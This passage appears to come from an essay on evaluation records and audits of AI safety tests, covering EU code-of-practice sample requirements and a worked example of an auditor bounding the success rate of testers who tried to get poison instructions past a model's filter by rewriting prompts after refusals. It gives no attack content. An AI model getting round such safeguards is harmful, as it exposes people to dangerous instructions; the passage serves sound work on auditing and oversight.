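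Model names are too imprecise for such records. OpenAI notes in the same card that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. Such records also need dates. The card reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack designed by the Institute in one of ten attempts, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports two in ten. Both figures could be right if the Institute ran or scored the test again, and a log with dates and run numbers would show whether it did.

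Suppose the poison developer had changed its filter after the first 30 testers. Only 20 testers would have attacked the released version, and the upper bound per tester would rise from 5.8 to 13.9 percent. The developer could still use the earlier results if it had good evidence that the change had not weakened the filter, but a log entry that reads "minor update" would not be enough.

### What the rules ask for

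The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to describe their evaluations to the EU's AI Office and to keep the documentation for at least ten years. They also agree to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

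A regulator can see from five samples what an evaluation looked like, but can hardly use them to check a claim about rare failures. If 1 percent of the attempts in a log had succeeded, five random samples would include a success only about 5 percent of the time. The regulator's right to ask for more samples is therefore the more useful part of the provision.

Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry that can help people find a qualified auditor. How much an audit can establish will depend on the records the auditor receives. An auditor with only a developer's summary can check the summary's calculations but cannot regrade answers or look for missing runs.

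### An auditor reads the poison log

Suppose an auditor has full access to the poison campaign's records. The model and filter versions match the released system and did not change during the campaign. The server records contain no conversations from the test accounts beyond the 3,000 in the log, and the developer's registration lists no other runs. Two people read the 90 answers that the grader refused to judge and find no instructions in them. The auditor then gives the grader 59 answers known to contain such instructions, some of them disguised, and it flags all 59.

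The transcripts show testers rewriting their prompts after each refusal, so the auditor counts each tester as one trial. According to the recruitment records, the developer drew the 50 testers at random from a list of 2,000 freelance security specialists, and the testers worked separately.

With no recorded successes among 50 testers, the upper bound is 5.8 percent. The grader's perfect score on 59 answers leaves open that it misses up to one success in 20, and allowing for this raises the bound to about 6.1 percent. Each of the two calculations has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the auditor can claim at least 90 percent confidence in the combined result. The strongest sentence that the log supports is:

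> With at least 90 percent confidence, at most about 6.1 percent of the specialists on this list would obtain the poison instructions from this version within 60 attempts, under the conditions of this test.

That allows for about 122 successful people on the list. If the developer had taken 50 volunteers instead of a random sample, the auditor could report only that these 50 people made 3,000 attempts and that the grading found no successes. The developer might prefer to say that the safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, but that claim requires independent attempts, and the transcripts show that these were not independent.

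The sentence is valid even though the campaign had no positive control, because it concerns only what people on this list could do, whatever their skill. But without one, an auditor cannot conclude from the log that the safeguard is strong.
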